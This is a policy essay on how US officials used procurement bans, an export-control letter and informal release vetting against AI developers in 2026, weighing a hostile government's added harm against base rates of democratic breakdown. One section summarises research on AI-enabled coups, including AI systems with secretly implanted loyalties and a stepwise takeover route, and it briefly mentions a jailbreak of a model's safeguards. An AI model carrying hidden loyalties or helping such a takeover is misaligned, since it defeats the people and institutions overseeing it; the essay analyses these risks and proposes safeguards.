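Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked both posts and the section 3252 designation on March 26, 27 days after the posts. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

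Lin's final ruling on August 27 went further, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She relied on the officials' words and on the timing of the posts, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Other conduct also undercut the claim of danger. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." By April the White House was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software vulnerabilities.

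Anthropic's loss on separation of powers matters for the design of legal limits. It had argued, citing the steel seizure case, that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that it had not shown this. Its free speech argument succeeded, so the result depended heavily on evidence of motive.

A more careful government would leave less of that evidence. Lin distinguished her case from one in which another court upheld an executive order that a federal employees' union had challenged. In that case, the hostile remarks were in the accompanying talking points, not in the order itself, which had a legitimate security rationale. An official who wanted to punish an AI company could learn from this to keep his reasons off social media and prepare a security memo before acting. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a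 contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The outcome depended largely on a few words. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought its intentions irrelevant under this statute.

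The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of an ordinary disagreement over contract terms, not because of Anthropic's speech. Lin considered much the same events and found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, but she was also judging the posts, which were far broader and angrier than the designation before the appeals court. The litigation has therefore not settled whether the government's aim was legitimate.

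Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review gives more ordinary examples of suppliers that might count as a risk, such as a cloud company that can cut off customers for not paying or a developer that can send out software updates. A hostile government would find this statute much more useful than section 3252, because it would not have to show that the supplier meant harm. It could also declare the matter urgent, as Hegseth did, and act before hearing from the supplier. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from civilian agencies.

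Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the panel turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to December 4, when the exclusion had been in force for nine months, mention no decision.

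Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, in one of the largest listings in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company still claims that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. Anthropic could afford to refuse the ultimatum and pay for two lawsuits. A developer that depended on one government contract would have had much more reason to give in on February 27, and the public might never have heard of the dispute.

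### The June export control letter

On June 12, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A U.S. official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department under export control law. It was the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

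Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limited some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave a smaller group Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

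The worry was plausible. In May, Michael had called an earlier Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. A reliable jailbreak would have given anyone with a Fable 5 account some of the abilities that Anthropic was keeping from the public. But outsiders could not tell how reliable the method was, since they knew about the government's concern only from the company's statement.

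Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. A developer cannot easily tell who is behind a request that arrives through a company's sales software or an automated agent working for several people. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners inside the United States. Because violations could bring prison sentences, shutting everything down was the cautious course. The government therefore got a nationwide shutdown from a law that covers only exports, without having to claim any power over American users.

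Nationality was also a poor indicator of who posed a danger. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and the ban cut off access for foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguard. Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

The Commerce Department withdrew the letter on June 30, after nineteen days. Even a court as quick as the one in the steel case would have ruled too late to help. Anthropic got relief by persuading the department to change its mind. The withdrawal also meant that no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

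This is the clearest example of how quickly a sitting government can act while publishing few reasons, but it is weak evidence of abuse. Officials who honestly feared a wave of cyberattacks might have sent the same letter, and the government lifted the order in less than three weeks. Public accounts of the jailbreak don't confirm that the government was harsher on Anthropic than it would have been on a friendlier company, though the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon gives reason to suspect it.

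### Influence over new models without an order

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first limit GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organizations. Stratfor attributes this to pressure from the administration. There is no sign that OpenAI received an order like Anthropic's, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models for two weeks, and it could expect cooperation to do it less harm.

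The legal basis was weak, since Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and the administration had not finished the framework for it when OpenAI made its announcement. In July, news reports described the White House as deciding who would get new models, and the White House denied that it grants approvals. Both accounts may be accurate, because an official who only advises a company on which customers are safe has not legally approved anything, even if the company would not dare to ignore the advice.

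In October, Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits if a developer could expect to face consequences for releasing a model against official advice. This has not been tested, because OpenAI complied.

Limiting a model's first users can also be sensible. In April, without any government order, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. Anthropic chose the partners and was responsible for bad choices. When officials influence the choice, a company left off the list does not know whether it failed a security check, displeased someone, or was never considered. A hostile government could keep a newspaper or a political opponent's software supplier off the list without issuing a refusal. There is no public evidence that the administration did this in 2026. Stratfor raises a different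 objection, that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

The developer has almost no remedy, because it agreed to the government's terms. It could argue that officials coerced it, citing *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that regulators may not pressure businesses in order to punish or suppress speech they dislike. But a review of whether a model can break into computers is not obviously aimed at speech, and a company that had just accepted the terms would be poorly placed to sue over them. Its excluded customers would find it even harder to sue, because they would have no decision to challenge.

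### How a statutory process might have changed each case

None of the three episodes involved a law written for AI, so they don't show directly whether officials would have used such a law better or worse. What happened can still be compared with what a defined procedure would have required.

The Pentagon already had a procedure to follow. Besides the written finding about less intrusive measures, section 3252 requires consultation and notice to Congress, and Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth announced the designation before completing these steps. His letters to Congress did not mention any less intrusive measures he had considered, and the government conceded procedural errors in court. The requirements did not prevent the designation, but they gave Lin grounds to strike it down. According to Anthropic's petition, however, the D.C. Circuit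 treated shortcomings in the section 4713 process as harmless because a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

A drafter could remove that excuse by making a designation void unless the supplier has had notice and time to answer, with an exception for real emergencies that expires after a few days. The definition probably matters more, because if section 4713 had required an adversary or a hostile purpose, as section 3252 does, the Pentagon would probably have lost both cases. It could still have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from someone else.

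In June, a statute could have required the Commerce Department to give Anthropic its technical evidence within a day or two and to consider a narrower step, such as disabling Fable 5's cybersecurity functions until the company had repaired the safeguard. Most customers might then have kept the model, but a serious jailbreak could have stayed in use while the two sides argued. If the statute had instead allowed officials to stop a model outright, pending a hearing, the shutdown might easily have lasted longer than nineteen days, and the company would have had weaker grounds to dispute it.

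A statute would make the most difference for new models, because the current process for them has no public rules. De Mooy suggests using a trigger such as training compute only to select models for closer examination, since developers can stay under a threshold or add dangerous abilities cheaply after training. Officials would then test for those abilities and consider how widely, and in what form, the developer plans to release the model. A statute could also let the developer go ahead if officials haven't objected in writing by a deadline, and give excluded customers a right to learn why they were excluded.

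The Supreme Court imposed comparable rules on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring a censor who wanted to stop a film to go to court promptly and prove the case there. Whether the release of an AI model deserves the same protection is unsettled, so Congress would have to write such rules into the statute to be sure they applied. The drawback is that a licensing statute would make review compulsory. Under such a statute, OpenAI would not have had the legal freedom it had in June to release GPT-5.6 to everyone.

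## Estimating the harm: what a hostile government could do with these powers

Once a law makes review compulsory, officials can withhold approval, and a hostile government could use that power to slow down a single critic. In the most extreme case, control over AI could help a head of government escape every legal limit, though this would require far more capable systems than the milder abuses.

### Delaying a critic's permit

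A hostile government could delay a company's model using only its power to license. Suppose the head of an AI company criticizes the president and then applies to release a model. The licensing office asks for another test, then for the raw results, then for a meeting with a second department. Officials can defend each request on safety grounds, and since they never refuse the application, the company has no decision to appeal. The company could show unfair treatment by comparing its wait with its competitors', but it would not normally see their files.

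Other developers notice the delay, and some of them stop criticizing the government. A government could do much of this without AI licensing, because AI companies also need building permits, grid connections and visas for their staff.

### Trading approvals for money or favours

An official who can withhold permission can also sell it. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China to secure export licences, according to Lowenkron and Sasso (2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). The money was meant for the government, not for the president or his party.

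Critics immediately questioned whether this was legal. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application, as former officials pointed out to Export Compliance Daily (2025). An official at the licensing bureau noted that the licences did not mention the payment. The White House spokeswoman said the legality was "still being ironed out" and that the arrangement might extend to other companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no rule requiring it, and that the company had not yet shipped any H20 chips under the licences, according to Capital Brief.

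In December 2025 President Trump announced a 25 percent charge on sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, a White House official said the government would collect it as an import tax when the Taiwan-made chips entered the United States for a security review on their way to China.

The January 14 proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) sets a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips, citing American dependence on foreign suppliers. But it exempts chips for American data centers, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products and public agencies, along with any other use that the commerce secretary thinks would strengthen the domestic supply chain. The duty therefore applies to little besides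 chips that will be re-exported.

Dong (2026) makes three objections in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. She works for a legal advocacy group and wants companies and states to sue.

- **The fee ban.** The duty is still the price of a licence, even though customs officers collect it.
- **The taxing power.** Only Congress can levy taxes, and the trade law that the president cited lets him adjust imports for national security, not raise revenue from goods bound for export.
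- **The Export Clause.** The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government could answer that the H20 travelled from Taiwan to China without being an American export, but this answer is weaker for the H200, which passes through the United States.

The government can reply that it charges nothing for considering an application and that the duty formally applies to imports. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February does not settle the dispute, because it concerned a different statute. Officials also defended the sales on their merits. The January licensing rule required buyer checks and capped shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

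The arrangement produced few sales at first. In July 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

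The episode is only limited evidence of corruption, since the president announced the terms publicly. But it shows that a ban on fees may not stop an administration from charging for a licence. The company that pays is also unlikely to sue, because it could lose the licence if it won. A hostile government would probably prefer favours, such as hiring an ally or closing a critic's account, to a percentage, because favours leave less of a record.

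### Identifying customers and researchers from records

Using these powers to find targets requires a compute registry or reporting rules that include names. A list of who rents large amounts of compute could reveal which newsroom is searching a large set of leaked documents, or which firm does data work for an opposition party. Files on foreign researchers' access to controlled technology could show officials whose visa to threaten.

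Officials can already demand customer records from a cloud company, but they usually have to name a target first, and the company can object in court. With a registry of names, they could search everyone on it at once without telling anybody. The harm also lasts longer than the harm from a delayed permit, because officials will still know who was on the list after a later government has returned any licences.

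### Reserving the strongest models for the ruling group

Restricting a dangerous model to vetted users can be sensible, as with Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. But a government that decides who qualifies could give the model to its own political staff and keep it from everyone who might oppose them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. One risk it describes is exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. A head of state who alone had such systems could use them to win elections, find gaps in constitutional safeguards or break into military networks. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months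 could become an enormous gap in ability.

Releasing everything would give the same abilities to terrorists and foreign adversaries. The three researchers therefore want several independent bodies to share the dangerous capabilities and watch one another's use of them. They argue that strategic advice should usually be public, and that where this is too risky, developers should at least give it to auditors and representatives of all political parties. A vetted list that includes only the executive branch would not meet this standard, even if everyone on it had passed a fair security check.

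### Replacing people who might refuse orders

A leader who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed the help of many people, including commanders to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out. Each of them has to guess what the others will do, because joining a coup that fails can mean prison. If enough of them expect the others to refuse, refusing becomes the safer choice. Even after a successful coup, the new ruler needs officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy running.

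In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had ordered commanders to drag the lawmakers out, and it credited the vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

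Civil officials can also refuse. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of hundreds of the president's opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe instead of acting on it. But refusal can fail. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him and the army went in anyway.

Forethought identifies two more risk factors, both of which would weaken this check. The first is singular loyalty, in which AI systems that replace human staff openly obey one leader. Copies of the same system would all respond alike, so the leader would not have to worry about refusal spreading from one unit to the next. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' work. The leader would not need to automate the whole army either, because past coups have succeeded with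 a few battalions when others did not intervene.

The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution but follows someone else's hidden instructions. Company executives are the most likely to arrange this because they control how developers build the models. A head of state has less need for secrecy because he can claim a legitimate right to command soldiers and officials.

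The researchers sketch a route for a head of state that begins with steps that look lawful:

1. He brings frontier AI development under a new government agency, citing national security, and gains personal access to its best systems.
2. His party uses them for campaign strategy and persuasion, and wins large majorities.
3. He uses them to watch the population and to pick out opponents for prosecution.
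4. He stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and declares an emergency.
5. He dissolves the legislature once nobody is in a position to stop him.

In a military version of this scenario, the commander-in-chief insists that autonomous weapons obey him. Their designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict. A war or the threat of one then leads the military to deploy the weapons before anyone has tested them properly.

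Forethought's safeguards are meant to restore the check that human staff provide. Developers would train models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties. The military would buy from several suppliers, and no one person could command enough autonomous weapons to take over. The researchers would also avoid a single national AI project unless it were needed to reduce other dangers. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but think the safeguards would still deter leaders who would seize power only if it were easy.

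Their argument that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself seems less reassuring after 2026. A government can exclude a supplier that insists on its terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Reasons to doubt the coup scenario

The study describes possible paths and calls the risk "alarmingly high", which is a judgment rather than a measured probability. Its scenarios assume either very capable AI that is widely used in government or the armed forces, or a large secret lead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of forecasts of sudden change, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If armies also adopt it slowly, legislators will have years to notice a flawed chain of command.

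A hostile leader would also face practical obstacles. Until robots can fuel, arm and repair autonomous weapons, people have to do it, and they can refuse. Generals have reason to resist weapons that would make them unnecessary. The leader could not be certain that his AI systems would obey an illegal order, especially if their developer had trained them to follow the law, and he could hardly test this by rehearsing a coup. His opponents might also have capable AI.

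Forethought answers that competition between armies could overcome their caution. That is plausible in wartime, but the doubts still count heavily against a coup by robot soldiers in the near future. They count for less in civil offices, where replacing a tax examiner takes only software. A president would need to replace only enough of the tax service that a list like the one Walters received went to a system that would process it.

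### Judging the marginal harm

A control regime is responsible only for its marginal harm, meaning the harm a hostile government could not have done without it. For a particular use of the regime's powers, this depends on whether police, tax inspectors, government purchasing or existing emergency law could achieve the same result, and if so, whether they would be slower, more visible or easier to challenge in court. The table gives rough judgments for the United States.

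| Use | Power it needs | What the government could do anyway | What the regime adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a critic's permit | Licensing | Slow other permits; start a tax audit; send an export control letter | Some: direct control over the release date |
| Trade approvals | Licensing or export control | Trade contracts, tariff exemptions or merger approvals | Some: another valuable approval to sell |
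| Identify people | Registry or reports with names | Demand records from one company at a time | Little if it lists only sites; much if it lists users |
| Reserve the strongest models | Licensing by class of user | Buy early access; press developers privately | Much: a binding ban on other users |
| Replace officials and soldiers | Purchasing and command authority | Nearly all of it | Little directly, though exclusive access would help |

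A registry that lists only the owner, location and size of each large data center would give a hostile government little new power. These buildings use as much electricity as a town, and officials can find them through grid connections, building permits and property tax rolls. A government that wanted to close one could send the police or cut the power whether or not the registry existed.

A licence that specifies who may use the strongest models adds much more to a government's power, because one confidential decision would bind every developer. Without the licence, a government that wanted to keep such a model from an opposition party would have weaker options. A police raid would be public, and the party could still reach the model from another office. A tax audit would take months, and a purchasing ban would affect only companies that sell to the government. Private pressure might work,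 but officials would have to persuade every developer, and any of them could refuse or tell a reporter.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would limit that harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free tools already run small versions on ordinary computers, outside the cloud services that a government could monitor. The party would then have a weaker model instead of none, and its disadvantage would depend on the gap between the best open models and the licensed ones. If the government could also license the release of open-weight models, it could widen that gap.

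Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let them enforce existing laws against far more people, so the baseline level of abuse could also rise even if nobody created a control regime. Some parts of a regime might reduce abuse. For example, requiring developers to report their strongest internal models to legislators of both parties would make exclusive access harder to hide.

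## Estimating the likelihood of a hostile government

Weighing a hostile government's added harm (H) against the harm a control regime prevents (S) also requires p, the chance that such a government takes power while the regime exists. Political scientists' counts of how often democracies fail give a starting figure. For the United States, defensible estimates range from under 1 percent to about 40 percent over twenty years, mostly because they count different things.

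### Choosing the event and the comparison

Democratic breakdown, when a country no longer meets a stated definition of democracy, is rarer than democratic backsliding, a gradual weakening of elections, courts, media or other checks that often stops short of breakdown. Governments that win fair elections but are willing to misuse a particular power are more common than either. A breakdown rate would leave out the list of political opponents that President Nixon's White House gave the tax service in 1972, because the United States still counted as a democracy.

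The estimator next chooses a reference class, a group of countries similar enough to the one in question, and counts country-years. A country-year is one country observed for one year. Two failures in 100 country-years give an annual rate of 2 percent.

A reference class of all democracies includes many breakdowns, but most of them happened in countries unlike the United States. Using data from Polity, which scores how democratic governments are from −10 to +10, Treisman (2021) found in *Is democracy in danger?* that 73 percent of breakdowns occurred in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 a head. A class of old, rich democracies fits better but may contain no breakdowns.

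### What the historical studies found

In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. A democracy with income per person below $1,000 had about a one-in-eight chance of failing in any year, and the risk fell as income rose. No democracy failed with an income above $6,055, which was Argentina's level in 1975, the year before its army took power. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level.

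Milan Svolik studied whether democracies also become safer with age. In a 2008 article he separated consolidated democracies, which face very little risk, from others that may have survived by luck, and found that recessions endangered only the unconsolidated ones. In 2015 he distinguished military coups from takeovers by elected leaders, and found that new democracies eventually become much safer from coups but not from takeovers. A democracy's age is therefore less reassuring, because takeovers are now more common than coups. In Treisman's count of countries that lost the rating "Free" from Freedom House, an American watchdog group, elected leaders were responsible in 76 percent of cases and coups in 23 percent.

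Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argued in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) that backsliding seldom ends in breakdown in rich countries with a long record of competitive elections. Mounk replied in *The Danger is Real* (2022) that they were trying to revive a consensus "long dead". He and Roberto Foa had earlier argued that falling public support for democracy threatens it even in the West. Treisman found that public support was linked to later democracy scores among weaker democracies but not among liberal ones, which have strong courts and legislatures as well as fair elections.

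Treisman's own estimates come from survival models, which relate the yearly risk of failure to a country's income, growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and several other conditions. He ran the models on four datasets and entered the latest American figures, mostly from around 2018. The last column below shows his yearly risks extended to twenty years.

| Dataset | What counts as failure | Yearly risk for the US | Over 20 years |
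|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Score falls below 6 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| V-Dem | No longer a democracy, even a weak one | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| Freedom House | Loses the rating "Free" | 0.6% | 11% |
| Lexical Index | No longer holds competitive elections | 0.00002% | 0.0004% |

On the Polity figures, democracy in Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to fail as democracy in the United States in 2018. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and a check of his method gave mixed results. Simplified models, using only income and state strength and data up to 1999, predicted 22 Polity breakdowns between 2000 and 2018, the same number that occurred. They predicted 19 V-Dem breakdowns, but 40 occurred.

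Two later classifications also raise doubts about the low figures. Polity, the source of the 0.04 percent figure, coded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman rejects that decision as inconsistent with Polity's own rules, and he may be right. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, stopped classing the country as a liberal democracy in its ratings for 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). Treisman's models had also put the risk of that change very low. Either something unlikely happened, the models leave out something important, or the experts who supply the ratings have become too pessimistic.

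Stanford University's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of Treisman's work, describes the odds of American democracy breaking down as extremely low, but an erosion of its quality as "quite plausible". Erosion is closer to what a designer of AI controls has to worry about.

### Rich and old democracies that failed

Argentina is no longer the richest democracy to have failed. Leaving out foreign occupations, Treisman found that the richest was Hungary, which failed in 2018 with an income of about $26,000 a head, and the oldest was Greece, which failed in 1915 after 52 years of democracy. Venezuela failed in 2008 after 51 years. Argentina's income was $6,055 in 1985 prices, or roughly $12,700 in 2011 prices if one adjusts only for American inflation, so the income record has about doubled.

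American income was $55,000 in 2018, far higher than in any of these cases. But a line drawn just above the richest failure will always have no failures above it, because that is how it was chosen. Someone who relied on the Argentine line in 1997 would have thought Hungary safe once its income passed that line.

Some of the exceptions are weak. Portugal lost V-Dem's liberal democracy rating in 2020 after 44 years but remained a democracy on V-Dem's broader measure. Malaysia's democracy failed by Polity's definition in 2014, when income was $22,000 per person, but one coalition had governed since independence, so it is debatable how democratic the country had been.

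Hungary is a stronger case, and it also shows that a breakdown can end. Voters removed its ruling party in 2026 (Langfitt, 2026, *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*). Polish voters had done the same in 2023. But by V-Dem's dating, Hungary was not a democracy for eight years, and its government had also brought regulators under its control. A hostile government with a licensing power could delay many permits in eight years.

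### Turning a yearly rate into a long-term risk

If the yearly risk h is constant, the chance of getting through T years without a failure is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The last column shows how many times larger than S the added harm H must be for a regime lasting twenty years to do more harm than good.

| Yearly risk | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | H must exceed S by |
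|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 50 times |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 22% | 10 times |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% | 3 times |

Twenty years may be too short a period for this estimate. The Defense Production Act is 76 years old, and a yearly risk of 0.5 percent compounds to about 32 percent over 76 years. Drafters of a permanent statute should estimate the risk over its likely lifetime, not the term of the government that proposes it.

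Even in a class of countries where democracy has never failed, the risk of failure isn't zero. The usual way to estimate an upper bound is the rule of three. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − h)^n, which falls to 5 percent when h is about 3/n. Any higher risk would make the record surprising, so 3/n is the upper bound. For 1,500 country-years with no failures, that is about 0.2 percent a year, or 4 percent over twenty years. For Przeworski and Limongi's 736 safe years, it is about 0.4 percent a year, or 8 percent over twenty years.

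The rule assumes that each country-year is an independent test, which is untrue. Data from France in 1985 adds little to data from France in 1984, and a recession or war can strain many countries at once. Skeptonomics' blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* raises this objection to a much lower estimate by Przeworski. The sample has 1,076 democracy-years, but nobody knows how many independent observations they are worth. The post estimates the risk at 0.2 to 1 percent a year, about 10,000 times Przeworski's figure, but says there is no good way to choose within that range. Over twenty years, the risk would be 4 to 18 percent.

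A forecaster who is unsure about the yearly rate should average the long-term risks that the plausible rates imply, not pick the most likely rate. Suppose yearly rates of 0.1 percent and 2 percent seem equally plausible. They imply twenty-year risks of about 2 and 33 percent, which average to about 18 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the higher rate. Someone who is only fairly confident in Treisman's low figures should therefore arrive at an estimate well above them.

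### Whether the ratings measure decline correctly

*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) questions the evidence that democracy has declined worldwide. Much of that evidence comes from experts' judgments, and experts who keep reading that democracy is in crisis may now rate the same conduct more harshly. Little and Meng looked at facts that require less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

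V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that such facts miss much of what modern leaders do. A ruling party can take over broadcasters and intimidate judges without winning elections by a suspicious margin. The researchers also examined individual experts' ratings and found little support for the claim that growing pessimism had produced the decline. Treisman disputed the alarm on different grounds, arguing that global democracy remains near its all-time high even on the subjective measures.

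Part of this disagreement is about how to average. Nord and colleagues estimate that democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level in the average country but to its 1978 level for the average person, because several very populous countries have declined. V-Dem's steering committee stresses in its statement on the same data that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Neither average helps much with AI controls, which depend on a few states with chips, laboratories or chipmaking machines.

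The type of decline matters more. For the United States, V-Dem recorded the largest falls in checks on the executive, the rule of law and free expression, and little or no change in how elections are run. Little and Meng prefer to measure decline by election results, which would miss most of these falls. A licensing office belongs to the executive, so preventing its misuse depends on the checks that V-Dem's experts think have weakened.

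### How the United States and other chokepoint states rate

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) compares three international ratings, including one from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. The table adds Bright Line Watch's July survey of 568 political scientists, reported in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

| Rating | Scale | 2024 | Latest | Description of the US |
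|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0–1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | A democracy, but no longer a liberal one |
| Freedom House | 0–100 | 84 | 81 | Free |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0–10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy |
| Bright Line Watch experts | 0–100 | 67 | 60 | 55% say fair elections with moderate checks; 41% say unfair elections with weak checks |

All four fell, but by very different amounts. V-Dem's drop is the largest in its American records, which go back to 1789, and it is large even allowing for the margin of error, which puts the latest score between 0.51 and 0.62. Freedom House's score fell by three points, which its announcement says tied with one other country for the sharpest decline among the 88 it rates Free. V-Dem's index gives heavy weight to limits on the executive, while Freedom House covers a wide range of political rights and personal freedoms, many of which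 changed little in a year.

The experts also disagree about how to classify the United States. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, told Michigan Public (2026) in February that the country had already become an "electoral autocracy", a harsher classification than V-Dem's own. In the same report, Steven Levitsky, a Harvard political scientist, described the country as a mild form of competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the government tilts them in its own favour.

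The November midterms, in which the president's party lost both chambers of Congress, are evidence against the harsher descriptions. Sides and Lee (2026) note in *What the midterm showed about American democracy* that turnout was the second highest for a midterm in more than a century and that redrawn districts did not save the majority. Langfitt reports that political scientists had widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the results, but this did not happen. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026) that President Trump accepted the losses at first but has since walked that back.

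The vote lowers the risk that a leader cannot be removed, but it is weaker evidence of what he may do with his powers while he remains in office. Levitsky expects the president to keep trying, with less success now that Democrats control Congress. V-Dem's scores describe the end of 2025, and their election components still rest on the 2024 vote, so they do not yet reflect the later vote or Democratic control of Congress.

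Several other states have AI chokepoints. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. Freedom House has scored the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan above 90 for years. South Korea also ranks above the United States, according to eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*, and V-Dem lists it among the countries that improved markedly in 2025.

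South Korea recovered after President Yoon's attempt at martial law failed, so that year counts as safe in a tally of democratic breakdowns. Near misses like this suggest that the risk in rich democracies is higher than the tally alone implies.

The ratings leave out the risk of invasion, which is the most obvious danger for Taiwan. The largest one-year fall in V-Dem's data is the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany occupied it. Treisman excludes such cases from his income and age records, which is reasonable for a study of how democracies decay. But an occupier would also gain control of the chokepoint, so a planner has to add the risk of invasion separately. Allied states' risks may also be linked, since one war or recession could destabilize several at once.

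### Adjusting the rate for the country at hand

A base rate should be adjusted for current evidence. Suppose the yearly risk for countries of this kind is 0.5 percent, or odds of 1 to 199. If the signs now visible are ten times as common in countries about to fail as in countries that survive, the odds become 10 to 199, or about 5 percent for the coming year. The factor of ten is the weak point, because Treisman's models start from income and age, and no comparable body of cases shows how much a fall like America's should count in a country so rich.

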